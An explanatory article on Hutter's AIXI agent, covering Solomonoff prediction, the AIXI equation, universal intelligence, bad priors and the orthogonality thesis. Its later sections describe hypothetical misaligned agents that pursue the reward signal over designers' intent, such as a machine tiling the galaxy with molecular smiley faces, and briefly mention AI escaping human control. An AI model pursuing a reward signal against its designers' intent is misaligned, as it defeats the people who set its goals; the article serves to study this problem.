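# AIXI: the ideal reward maximiser and why it can ignore what its designers intended

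## How AIXI learns and chooses

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which combined a theory of prediction with a theory of decision. His 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* develops the theory rigorously. The name combines AI with the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the agent's beliefs in Hutter's notation.

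No computer can run AIXI. Researchers use it as a limiting case to study what learning and planning would look like with unlimited computing time. Google DeepMind's textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory around AIXI at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence, beyond systems that outperform large organisations of people.

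AIXI's definition specifies how the agent learns and plans, but the goal of that learning and planning depends on a numerical reward the agent receives from outside. Whether that reward matches what the designers wanted the agent to bring about is a separate question, because of how the parts of the definition fit together.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

The agent and its environment interact in steps. In step *k* the agent performs an action, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. The environment is whatever receives the actions and returns the percepts, so it includes the room, the people in it and, if the agent plays chess, the opponent. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

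Rewards can be rare. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer) joined only by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

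AIXI assumes very little about its environment. Most methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, rely on meeting the same or similar situations repeatedly. Hutter wanted to cover richer environments. By his rough figures, an agent with video-like inputs might run for 2³² steps and face about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and percept, so it would almost never encounter the same thing twice. AIXI therefore treats its complete history, which never recurs, as its situation.

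If the agent knew its environment, it would only need to calculate the expected reward of every policy and pick the best. Hutter says there is nothing remarkable in this part of his theory. The hard part is choosing a policy when the environment is unknown, and for that he used ideas from Ray Solomonoff.

### Predicting with every program at once

In 1964, Solomonoff published a theory of how to predict the next bit in a string. His method uses all the programs that could have printed the string so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

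The weights come from a thought experiment with a coin. Take a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of 3 bits turns up with probability 1/8, one of 10 bits with probability 1/1024, and in general a program of length ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. The universal prior ξ gives a string *x* the probability that the machine, fed like this, prints something that starts with *x*:

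$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal machine, *p* runs over the programs whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits.

Suppose the observer has seen 01 repeated fifty times. One program prints 01 forever, and another prints 01 fifty times and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but the second program has to contain the number fifty and an instruction to switch. If that takes ten extra bits, its weight is smaller by a factor of 1024. The observer therefore expects another 01 but still gives the switch to zeros a small probability. Hutter traces the practice of keeping every explanation that fits to Epicurus, and the preference for the simplest to William of Ockham.

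Suppose the string comes from some computable probability distribution μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared gap between his predictions and the true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite string and averaged over what μ may produce, stays below ½ ln 2 · K(μ), give or take a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 347. Since the sum is finite, the gaps must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The observer does not need to know μ or K(μ) for this to work.

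### The equation

Hutter's step was to let the observer act. A program now stands for an environment: it takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts. The agent weighs these programs just as Solomonoff weighed his, and plans against the weighted crowd of them. Hutter gives the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

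In the AIXI equation, *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current step, *m* is the agent's last step, and *q* is a program that acts as the environment. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

The rightmost sum takes one complete course of events, from the first step to step *m*, and adds up the weights of all programs that would return exactly those percepts in response to exactly those actions. Everything before step *k* has already happened, so a program that got even one past percept wrong drops out of the sum for every possible future. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. The sum is the weight AIXI gives to one particular future, given a particular series of actions.

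The term in square brackets is the total reward this future would bring from now until the end, and the formula multiplies it by the weight.

The averages and choices alternate to the left of the bracket. The agent starts at the last step, *m*, and picks the action with the highest expected reward for every possible history up to that point. It then steps back to *m* − 1, averages over the percepts that might arrive there, and picks the best action given that it will act well afterwards. It repeats this until it reaches the present step, *k*. Chess programs use a similar scheme, but they assume the opponent will make the most damaging reply, where AIXI takes an average. The agent then carries out the action it chose for step *k*, receives a real percept, adds it to the history and begins the whole calculation again.

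The weights in the formula do not add up to 1, as probabilities should, but dividing them all by their total would not change the ranking of the actions. Each *q* is deterministic, but the formula also covers noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. Current papers often write the model in terms of the mixture directly. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) give each environment ν a prior weight *w*(ν), add the weighted environments into a single environment ξ, and define AIXI as the best policy in ξ.

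### A choice between two levers

Infinitely many programs fit any real history, but suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only two do. Suppose also that the agent has one step remaining and can pull either a left or a right lever.

| Program | Weight | Share of the total | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits long | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits long | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

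The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their shares of the total weight are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left lever.

Suppose the agent has one more step than it expected, and the left lever gives a reward of 0. Only the 5-bit program predicted that, so the 3-bit program is eliminated and the 5-bit program's share rises from 0.2 to 1. The values become 0 for left and 1 for right, and AIXI switches to the right lever. It needs no separate rule for changing its mind, because the eliminated program is no longer part of the sum over programs.

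A single percept could overturn a belief of 0.8 because the programs here make definite predictions. In a noisy environment, the belief would shift in the same direction but gradually, as many programs that differ in their noise are ruled out a few at a time.

### Exploration and long plans

Designers of learning systems usually have to decide how often a system should try something new when it already knows a decent option. Many add a rule, such as taking a random action every so often. AIXI has no such rule, and changing the payments shows why it doesn't need one.

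Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, while the right lever gives 0 under the short program and 1 under the long one. With one step to go, the expected reward is 0.5 for left and only 0.2 for right, so AIXI pulls left. With ten steps to go, always pulling left brings 5. Pulling right once shows which program is true. If it is the long one (share 0.2), AIXI keeps pulling right and collects 10 in total. If it is the short one (share 0.8), AIXI switches to left for the remaining nine steps and collects 4.5. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever first. The two plans have the same expected total with four steps to go, and with fewer than four, always pulling left is better.

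Each later "max" in the formula stands to the right of an earlier sum over percepts, so the agent picks its second action separately for each percept that might follow the first. Information has value in the calculation because it improves later choices. AIXI will give up reward to get information, but no more than it expects to gain from those better choices.

How an agent plans depends on how far ahead it looks. In Hutter's chess example, the agent plays a series of games and receives a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins. An agent that looks many moves beyond the typical length of a game tries to win as many games as it can as quickly as possible, and will sacrifice a piece to do so. An agent that looks only one move ahead plays terribly, even if the operator refines the reward by counting the pieces on the board.

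AIXI can still fail through bad luck. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and action 0 leads to "hell", where it is always 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must pick an action, and either choice leads to hell in one of them. In another of his examples, only one of *N* actions ever gives a reward, so an agent may need *N* − 1 failures before it finds the right one. If it takes 20 bits to name an action, that is about a million failures, whereas the guaranteed limit on errors for Solomonoff's passive observer grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

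The general cause of this contrast is that an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, while an observer sees the same string whatever he guesses. The agent's beliefs need to converge on the truth only about the actions it takes, so it may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes.

By definition, AIXI is optimal on average over environments, weighted by its own starting weights. Hutter also proved that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, a property he regards as the least one should demand. Neither result guarantees that AIXI will succeed in the environment it is actually in. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter which shows that, on a scale where the highest return is 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee near-optimal performance everywhere. For any margin smaller than 1/4, each such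 policy has some environment in which it never settles within that margin of the best achievable value.

### What the definition takes for granted

The main assumption is that the environment is computable, meaning that some program could generate the agent's percepts, or their probabilities, from its actions. Hutter considers this assumption mild, and for physics it may well be. But it means that AIXI doesn't consider some interesting worlds, such as one containing a second AIXI, because AIXI itself is not computable.

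Hutter also assumes, for technical convenience, that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and that rewards are never negative and have an upper limit. He leaves the choice of universal machine *U* open. This choice changes the lengths of programs by a constant, which he thought unimportant, but a bad choice can matter a good deal.

Hutter was less comfortable with the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward, because somebody has to choose it. An infinite horizon would avoid that choice, but it can lead the agent to put off reward for ever, as Hutter shows with an example about holidays. An agent earns nothing on a working day and 1 on a day off, and a run of *n* working days entitles it to *n*² days off. If it lives for 110 days and knows the rule, its best plan is to work for the first 10 and rest for the remaining 100, for a total reward of 100.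 Alternating two days of work with four days off would bring only about 73. If the agent lives longer, it should work for longer before resting. If it lives for ever, one more day of work always lengthens the holiday it could take later, so it never stops working and its total reward is 0, the worst possible result.

The usual remedy is to discount rewards, so that each counts for a little less with every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per step, the agent cares mostly about the next hundred steps or so. Kim and Lee write the model this way. Hutter pointed out that any fixed factor introduces an arbitrary time scale, and he preferred to weight the reward at step *k* by 2^−K(*k*), where K(*k*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *k*. The weights then fall so slowly that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. In 2003 he wrote that he was unsure whether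 the choice of horizon was a detail or would turn out to be a central topic.

### Why no computer can run it

The last assumption is unlimited computation, and here "unlimited" means more than a very large machine.

The number of possible futures already makes planning difficult, even if the agent is given all their weights. With two actions and two possible percepts, an agent that plans 50 steps ahead by checking every branch must compare 4⁵⁰ courses of events, or about 10³⁰. That number is finite, so the task is still computable in principle.

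The weights are a worse obstacle. Adding them up requires knowing which programs reproduce the history, and the way to find out is to run them. Some will print the right percepts for a while and then stop printing. Such a program may be about to print the next percept, or it may run forever without printing anything more. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell these cases apart, so at any moment it is undecided whether some programs belong in the sum.

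Better programming could not make AIXI computable, by an argument that goes back to Solomonoff. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is an environment that runs the same predictor and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. This environment is also computable, and the predictor is wrong in it at every step. No computable method can therefore learn every computable environment, so the generality that makes AIXI powerful also makes it impossible to build.

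Hutter named AIXI's uncomputability as the model's major drawback in the abstract of his first paper. In his 2012 overview, he says more precisely that AIXI's actions for a finite lifetime are "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could keep improving its answer and would eventually stop changing it, but could never determine that it had reached that point. Computable versions exist, including his time- and length-bounded AIXI*tl*, but they require a lot of computing time or are less general.

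### Where the goal comes in

Hutter writes at the start of his first paper that AI systems should be useful to humans, but that except in special cases nobody knows in advance either the environment in which a system will operate or the utility function, the rule that scores how well things have gone. He presents his theory as a formal solution to both problems.

AIXI handles its unknown environment and its unknown goal differently. It predicts the environment using the universal prior, which covers every computable possibility and improves with each percept. Its goal is set by someone outside, who decides what is good and sends the agent a number, called "credit" in the 2000 paper and reward in later ones. Hutter sends this number only to the agent, and not to the environment, because humans will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The Stanford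 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes the aim as an agent that behaves optimally in all pairings of an environment and a utility function. Such an agent can't have a built-in goal of its own, because it would then fail in most of the pairings.

The goal appears in only one place in the equation, the bracket [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ]. The programs, their weights, the averages and the choices do not depend on what the designers hope for. If an operator gives a reward of 1 for every lost game of chess and 0 for every win, the same formula produces an agent that is extremely good at losing.

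AIXI's skill at learning does not by itself help the designers either. From its observations, the agent can work out who sends the rewards, what they are trying to achieve and when they make mistakes. This knowledge enters the sum over programs and makes the forecast of future rewards more accurate, but the quantity in the bracket is still the sum of the rewards.

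## AIXI as a yardstick of intelligence across all reward functions

Because AIXI's goal enters only through the reward, the same formula covers any task that someone can turn into a stream of rewards. Shane Legg, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, and Hutter used this to build a general measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that statement into an equation.

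### One score for every agent

The word "goals" in the sentence is awkward because the agent has to find out what its goal is. If the designers build a goal in, the agent has only that one. If they explain the goal in words, the test excludes every agent without a good command of language. Legg and Hutter therefore use the reward channel to convey the goal, which they compare to training an animal. In a narrow sense the animal always wants the same thing, perhaps a treat, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever trick the trainer rewards.

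The trainer's decision about what to reward is part of the environment, since the environment returns the reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the player should always guess one, which is right half the time. If a wrong guess wins the dollar instead, the coins behave as before but the environment is different, and the best guess is zero or two, since each is wrong three times out of four. An average over all environments is therefore also an average over all rewards.

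Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence Υ (upsilon) of a policy π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *E* is a set of computable environments, μ is one of them, *V* is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards across all the environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

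The total reward *V* raises the question of how much weight to give early rewards relative to later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a step, while another earns 0.2 a step during 80 steps of exploration and 1 a step from then on. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. A fixed discount on later rewards would build a single trade-off between early and late success into the measure. Legg and Hutter instead include in *E* only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so the trade-off depends on the environment.

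Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal shares, so the measure weights each environment μ by 2^−K(μ), which favours simple ones. Legg and Hutter justify this preference by Occam's razor, which they consider part of intelligence. An intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but the answer 58 earns no marks. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, which may differ from its difficulty. For example, an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

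The resulting ranking differs from everyday impressions. Legg and Hutter reason that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment, complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. A program that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action one time in ten, would score higher. It would do better still if it also remembered its last two actions and observations, and better again if it planned two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter are unsure where a human would rank. People cope well with very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, which may be little help in an arbitrary computable world.

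Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs and using them as test environments. Legg and Veness worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to the weights on principle. It supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting. That reason matters because the weights determine which agent ranks first.

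### Why AIXI comes first

An agent's universal intelligence is, up to a constant factor, its expected reward in an environment μ picked at random with probability proportional to the weight 2^−K(μ). The agent isn't told which environment it is in. Hutter had already defined AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward in this situation, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived Υ from an ordering of agents in Hutter's 2005 book, and that Hutter designed that ordering to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's first place is therefore not independent evidence of its intelligence, as it might be if somebody had devised the test without AIXI in mind. The ranking is only as convincing as the definition of intelligence and the weights used in Υ.

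The score is also an average, and an agent with the best average can lose badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for a "Yes" and loses it for a "No". After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player says "Yes" every time. But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot the player for a "Yes" in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

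Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the more intelligent answer because it was the best one given what the player knew. An unintelligent choice that succeeds by luck in this environment fails in most of the simpler ones, which have more weight. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe AIXI's optimality as achieving the highest expected reward under the universal prior.

### An upper limit for machine intelligence

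*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026, uses Υ as a scale for future systems. They call a system AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is much higher on the scale. As an illustration, they say it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Real systems can approach AIXI's position on the scale but never reach it.

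The score Υ helps make sense of phrases such as "more intelligent than any human organisation" when no list of tasks could be complete. Its use here is not literal, and there is no proposal to measure anyone's Υ. AIXI also gives a limit on how much a system can learn from a given amount of data, because no other prediction method makes fewer errors, on average over computable environments, than the one AIXI uses.

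AIXI is a learning method that starts from nothing, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure together. A fair comparison with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system could beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

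Genewein and colleagues admit several limits. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily. The researchers compare the theory's present state to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build a modern engine. AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, or represent itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to address both problems.

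A more basic objection is that an average over all computable worlds may be irrelevant to systems that will work in only one. One alternative could be to average only over tasks of current and future human interest. Genewein and colleagues argue that a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and introduce strong assumptions. They also concede that the choice of universal machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may matter in practice.

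### Skill at serving any reward

Because the measure is so broad, an agent's score can barely depend on whether it achieves the particular outcome its designers want. Suppose the designers' world, together with a reward for exactly what they want, takes 1,000 bits to describe. This environment has a weight of 2^−1000. Since the total reward in any environment is at most 1, getting no reward there would reduce an agent's score by at most 2^−1000, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Another environment with a description of similar length might reward the opposite of what the designers want, and success there would raise the score by about as much.

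A high Υ therefore indicates that an agent is good at finding out what brings reward and at getting it, whatever the reward is. It doesn't indicate which reward the agent will receive once somebody builds it, or whether that reward matches what the designers intended. The later dispute over common sense is mainly about how much an agent's knowledge of its designers' intention protects them.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong based an argument about intelligent agents in general on this indifference to the reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, which are the goals it pursues for their own sake.

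Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function. He excludes such goals and defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. This claim is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build or what happens to an agent's goals as it becomes more intelligent.

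Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI. If someone can measure whether a goal has been met, they can give AIXI a reward when the world meets it, and AIXI will maximise that reward with the greatest possible skill, whatever the goal. Since AIXI cannot exist, Armstrong then imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent to design a physically possible machine that will achieve some goal *G*. If the super-agent can do it, a highly intelligent real machine with goal *G* is possible.

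Anyone who denies the thesis must say that, for some *G*, both the super-agent and a human society with a million years, huge resources and every reason to succeed would fail to design such a machine. Armstrong adds that the society need not like *G*. A powerful and truthful being might offer great rewards for the design, threaten to destroy the society otherwise, and promise that nobody would ever run the algorithm. He finds it very hard to believe that every such attempt must fail.

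The weakest step is the first, which replaces a goal with a reward. AIXI pursues the reward, so it pursues *G* only as long as that is the best way to get the reward. Armstrong mentions in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, and he sets them aside. This does little harm to his main point, because an agent that pursues the reward signal instead of *G* is still extremely intelligent, and its intelligence has not made it moral. But the example doesn't show that AIXI can have any final goal about the world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly fills this gap by defining a version of AIXI that needs no rewards and maximises any utility function over its history that meets a continuity condition.

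The usual argument that AI threatens human survival combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Vincent Müller, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, and a co-author argue that the two cannot be premises of one argument, because the claim about superintelligence requires *general* intelligence while the orthogonality thesis requires *instrumental* intelligence.

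Universal intelligence covers a very wide range of environments, but it is instrumental in Müller's sense because it takes the reward as given and measures how well an agent obtains it. AIXI therefore supports the orthogonality thesis only for this kind of intelligence, and is no evidence about minds whose intelligence includes judging whether their own goals are worth having. But AIXI shows that an agent can do extremely well across all computable environments without being able to judge its goals, which makes it harder to argue that an agent would need this ability to escape human control.

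Armstrong advises designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they have to specify the goals themselves. They may do so exactly and only later realise that they wanted something else.

### Why some prefer "superoptimizer"

People easily forget this advice, partly because of the word "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite psychological studies in which laypeople associate intelligence with being creative, careful and socially competent, and think intelligent people are unlikely to be dishonest. The associations vary by culture, with Chinese respondents emphasising traits such as modesty and perseverance, and African respondents emphasising social skills. Almost all the associations are favourable, and Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that people who view intelligence positively assume it comes with other good qualities.

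Specialists can make the same mistake. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might turn out more moral than people, citing as partial evidence that people with higher IQs tend to commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that may explain this correlation.

They therefore use the term "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, its ability gives us no reason to expect it to be honest, decide that there are enough paperclips, or respond to moral arguments.

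Their concept is close to Legg and Hutter's description of intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, but they regard the formula that Legg built on it as only a first step. The formula tests agents only on rewards, and they want a measure that also covers goals about the state of the world. The formula also treats the agent as separate from the physical world in which it computes. "Superoptimizer" is therefore a broader idea than a high Υ, though neither specifies what the agent is trying to achieve.

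### How a bad prior makes AIXI foolish

The discussion so far has assumed that AIXI is competent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this depends on the choice of the universal machine *U*, which Hutter had once thought unimportant. The choice matters little for a passive predictor, because any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first receives a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the limit on the predictor's errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

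The main example is the dogmatic prior. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an agent gets 0.1 a step by idling. Its prior makes it 95% sure that any other action will bring zero reward for ever. Even if the other 5% of its belief were on environments that give the maximum reward, the expected reward from trying something else would be at most 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 a step. This is less than the 0.1 it gets from idling, so the agent keeps idling.

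The agent then receives 0.1, as it expected. The environment it is trying to avoid would also give this reward, because that environment differs from the ordinary ones only after the agent does something other than idle. The percept therefore doesn't help distinguish them, so the agent remains 95% sure. It will be just as sure after a million steps of idling, even if every other action would have given a reward of 1 per step from the beginning.

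In the two-lever example, a longer future made the doubtful lever worth trying, because a disappointed agent could return to the safe one. Here the agent expects the punishment to be permanent. Over *n* steps, idling brings 0.1*n* and the alternative at most 0.05*n*, so a longer future doesn't change the decision.

Leike and Hutter's theorem covers much more than idling. For any policy π that a computer can carry out, and any positive number ε, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows π as long as the expected reward from doing so stays above ε. They build this prior by mixing an ordinary universal prior with an environment that behaves identically while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. While the agent follows π, its belief in the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε), so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than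 ε. The 95% and 5% figures correspond to ε = 1/19. If the rewards from π become poor enough, the agent has little to lose by deviating and may do so.

The prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. The distortion is also small. Leike and Hutter estimate that the new machine needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run the old machine's programs, which is five bits for ε = 1/19.

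In a second construction, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps *m*, and every program begins with *m* random bits that scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Because all the scramblings have equal weight, the agent expects the same percepts whatever actions it chooses. Every policy then counts as optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

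These failures come from the agent's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the operator of the idling agent gives a reward of 1 for useful work, and useful work is exactly what the designers want. The reward is then right, but the agent still idles because it is wrong about what work would bring. An agent with a badly chosen reward may predict the consequences of its actions perfectly, and more accurate predictions make it better at bringing about the wrong thing. A better prior would help the idling agent but would not correct a bad reward.

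### What remains of the optimality claims

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to some easy tasks. Suppose an agent predicts a string of bits and receives 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns 1/3 on average, which is worse than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. A dogmatic AIXI choosing between several slot machines could stay forever with any machine that sometimes gave a reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the trap in the prediction task because it ignores threats about the distant future.

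The result affects the measure as well, since Υ also depends on a universal machine. Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor if both machines were simple. Leike and Hutter showed that if AIXI is built on one machine and scored on another, its Υ can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, which belongs to an agent that tries to *minimise* its expected reward. They also showed that any policy a computer can carry out, including always doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

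Hutter's other guarantee was that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This remains true, but Leike and Hutter proved that it is true of every policy, so it rules none out. If a policy and its rival differ, they choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever after the first policy's action and 0 for ever after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere.

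Leike and Hutter conclude that no non-trivial optimality result for AIXI remains that is independent of the choice of universal Turing machine, and they call AIXI a "relative theory". AIXI still has the highest score under its own prior and learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but nothing guarantees that this policy is good by another standard. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to a wider range of settings, and Meulemans and colleagues still use the dogmatic prior as their example of how AIXI can fail to converge on the best actions.

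*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* uses the same dependence on the universal machine to argue against Armstrong's conclusion. It treats the machine as a kind of body that interprets everything AIXI does, so changing the machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. It infers from this that intelligence and goals are not independent. The dependence is real, and may well make an agent on a given machine better at some goals than at others. But the machine affects how well the agent maximises its reward, not what the reward is, so designers who choose an excellent machine still have to decide what to reward.

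### Better priors and more exploration

One response is to look for a natural universal machine that favours no policy. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their own proofs as unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define in general. They describe an attempt from 2010 that rated machines by how easily other machines could simulate them, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. One could also require short translation programs to and from a reference machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine. The requirement may also exclude little when the favoured policy is simple, such as idling, because the dogmatic machine needs only a few extra bits to run ordinary programs and has a fairly short description itself.

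Another response is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. If it did anything other than idle even once and then received a reward above zero, that would refute the belief that had kept it idle. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds such exploration to an agent like AIXI. The average gap between the resulting agent's performance and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used.

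Because the criterion compares an agent only with what it "could still achieve", an agent stuck in an inescapable trap with hardly any reward can easily satisfy it. Leike and Hutter also note that BayesExp must take actions which, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If the idling agent's 95% belief were true, it would lose all its future reward by experimenting once. How much an agent should explore therefore depends on how far its prior can be trusted, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for a generally intelligent agent would be.

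## A machine rewarded for smiling faces, and the dispute over common sense

Designers who have found a good prior for AIXI still have to decide what to reward. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested human happiness in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He did not trust written rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he imagined a very clever machine searching them for loopholes like a lawyer. He preferred to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, in two stages. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when people are unhappy.

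Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people rate their lives at 8 and a tenth at 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, since a mother values each child and concentrates on the one who needs her. He also wanted the machines to do more than count smiles, by predicting future happiness and valuing people's health and wealth.

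### Yudkowsky's tiny smiling faces

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure, meaning code that runs as written but doesn't do what its programmers think it does. He imagined a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it did, a superintelligence that took its rewards from the network might cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

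The machine would seem to work well during development, because at that stage it can only produce smiles by pleasing people. The training photographs contain no molecular smileys, so training does not determine how the network will classify one. This does no harm until the machine can build them.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused the general framework of reinforcement learning with one particular kind of network, and that even this kind can learn to tell a smiley from a face. He also argued that the story contradicted itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human being. In an email exchange with Yudkowsky, he complained that trivial failures in primitive systems do not demonstrate a general problem. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* quotes the start of another reply,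 in which Hibbard says that whoever can build a superintelligence will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions.

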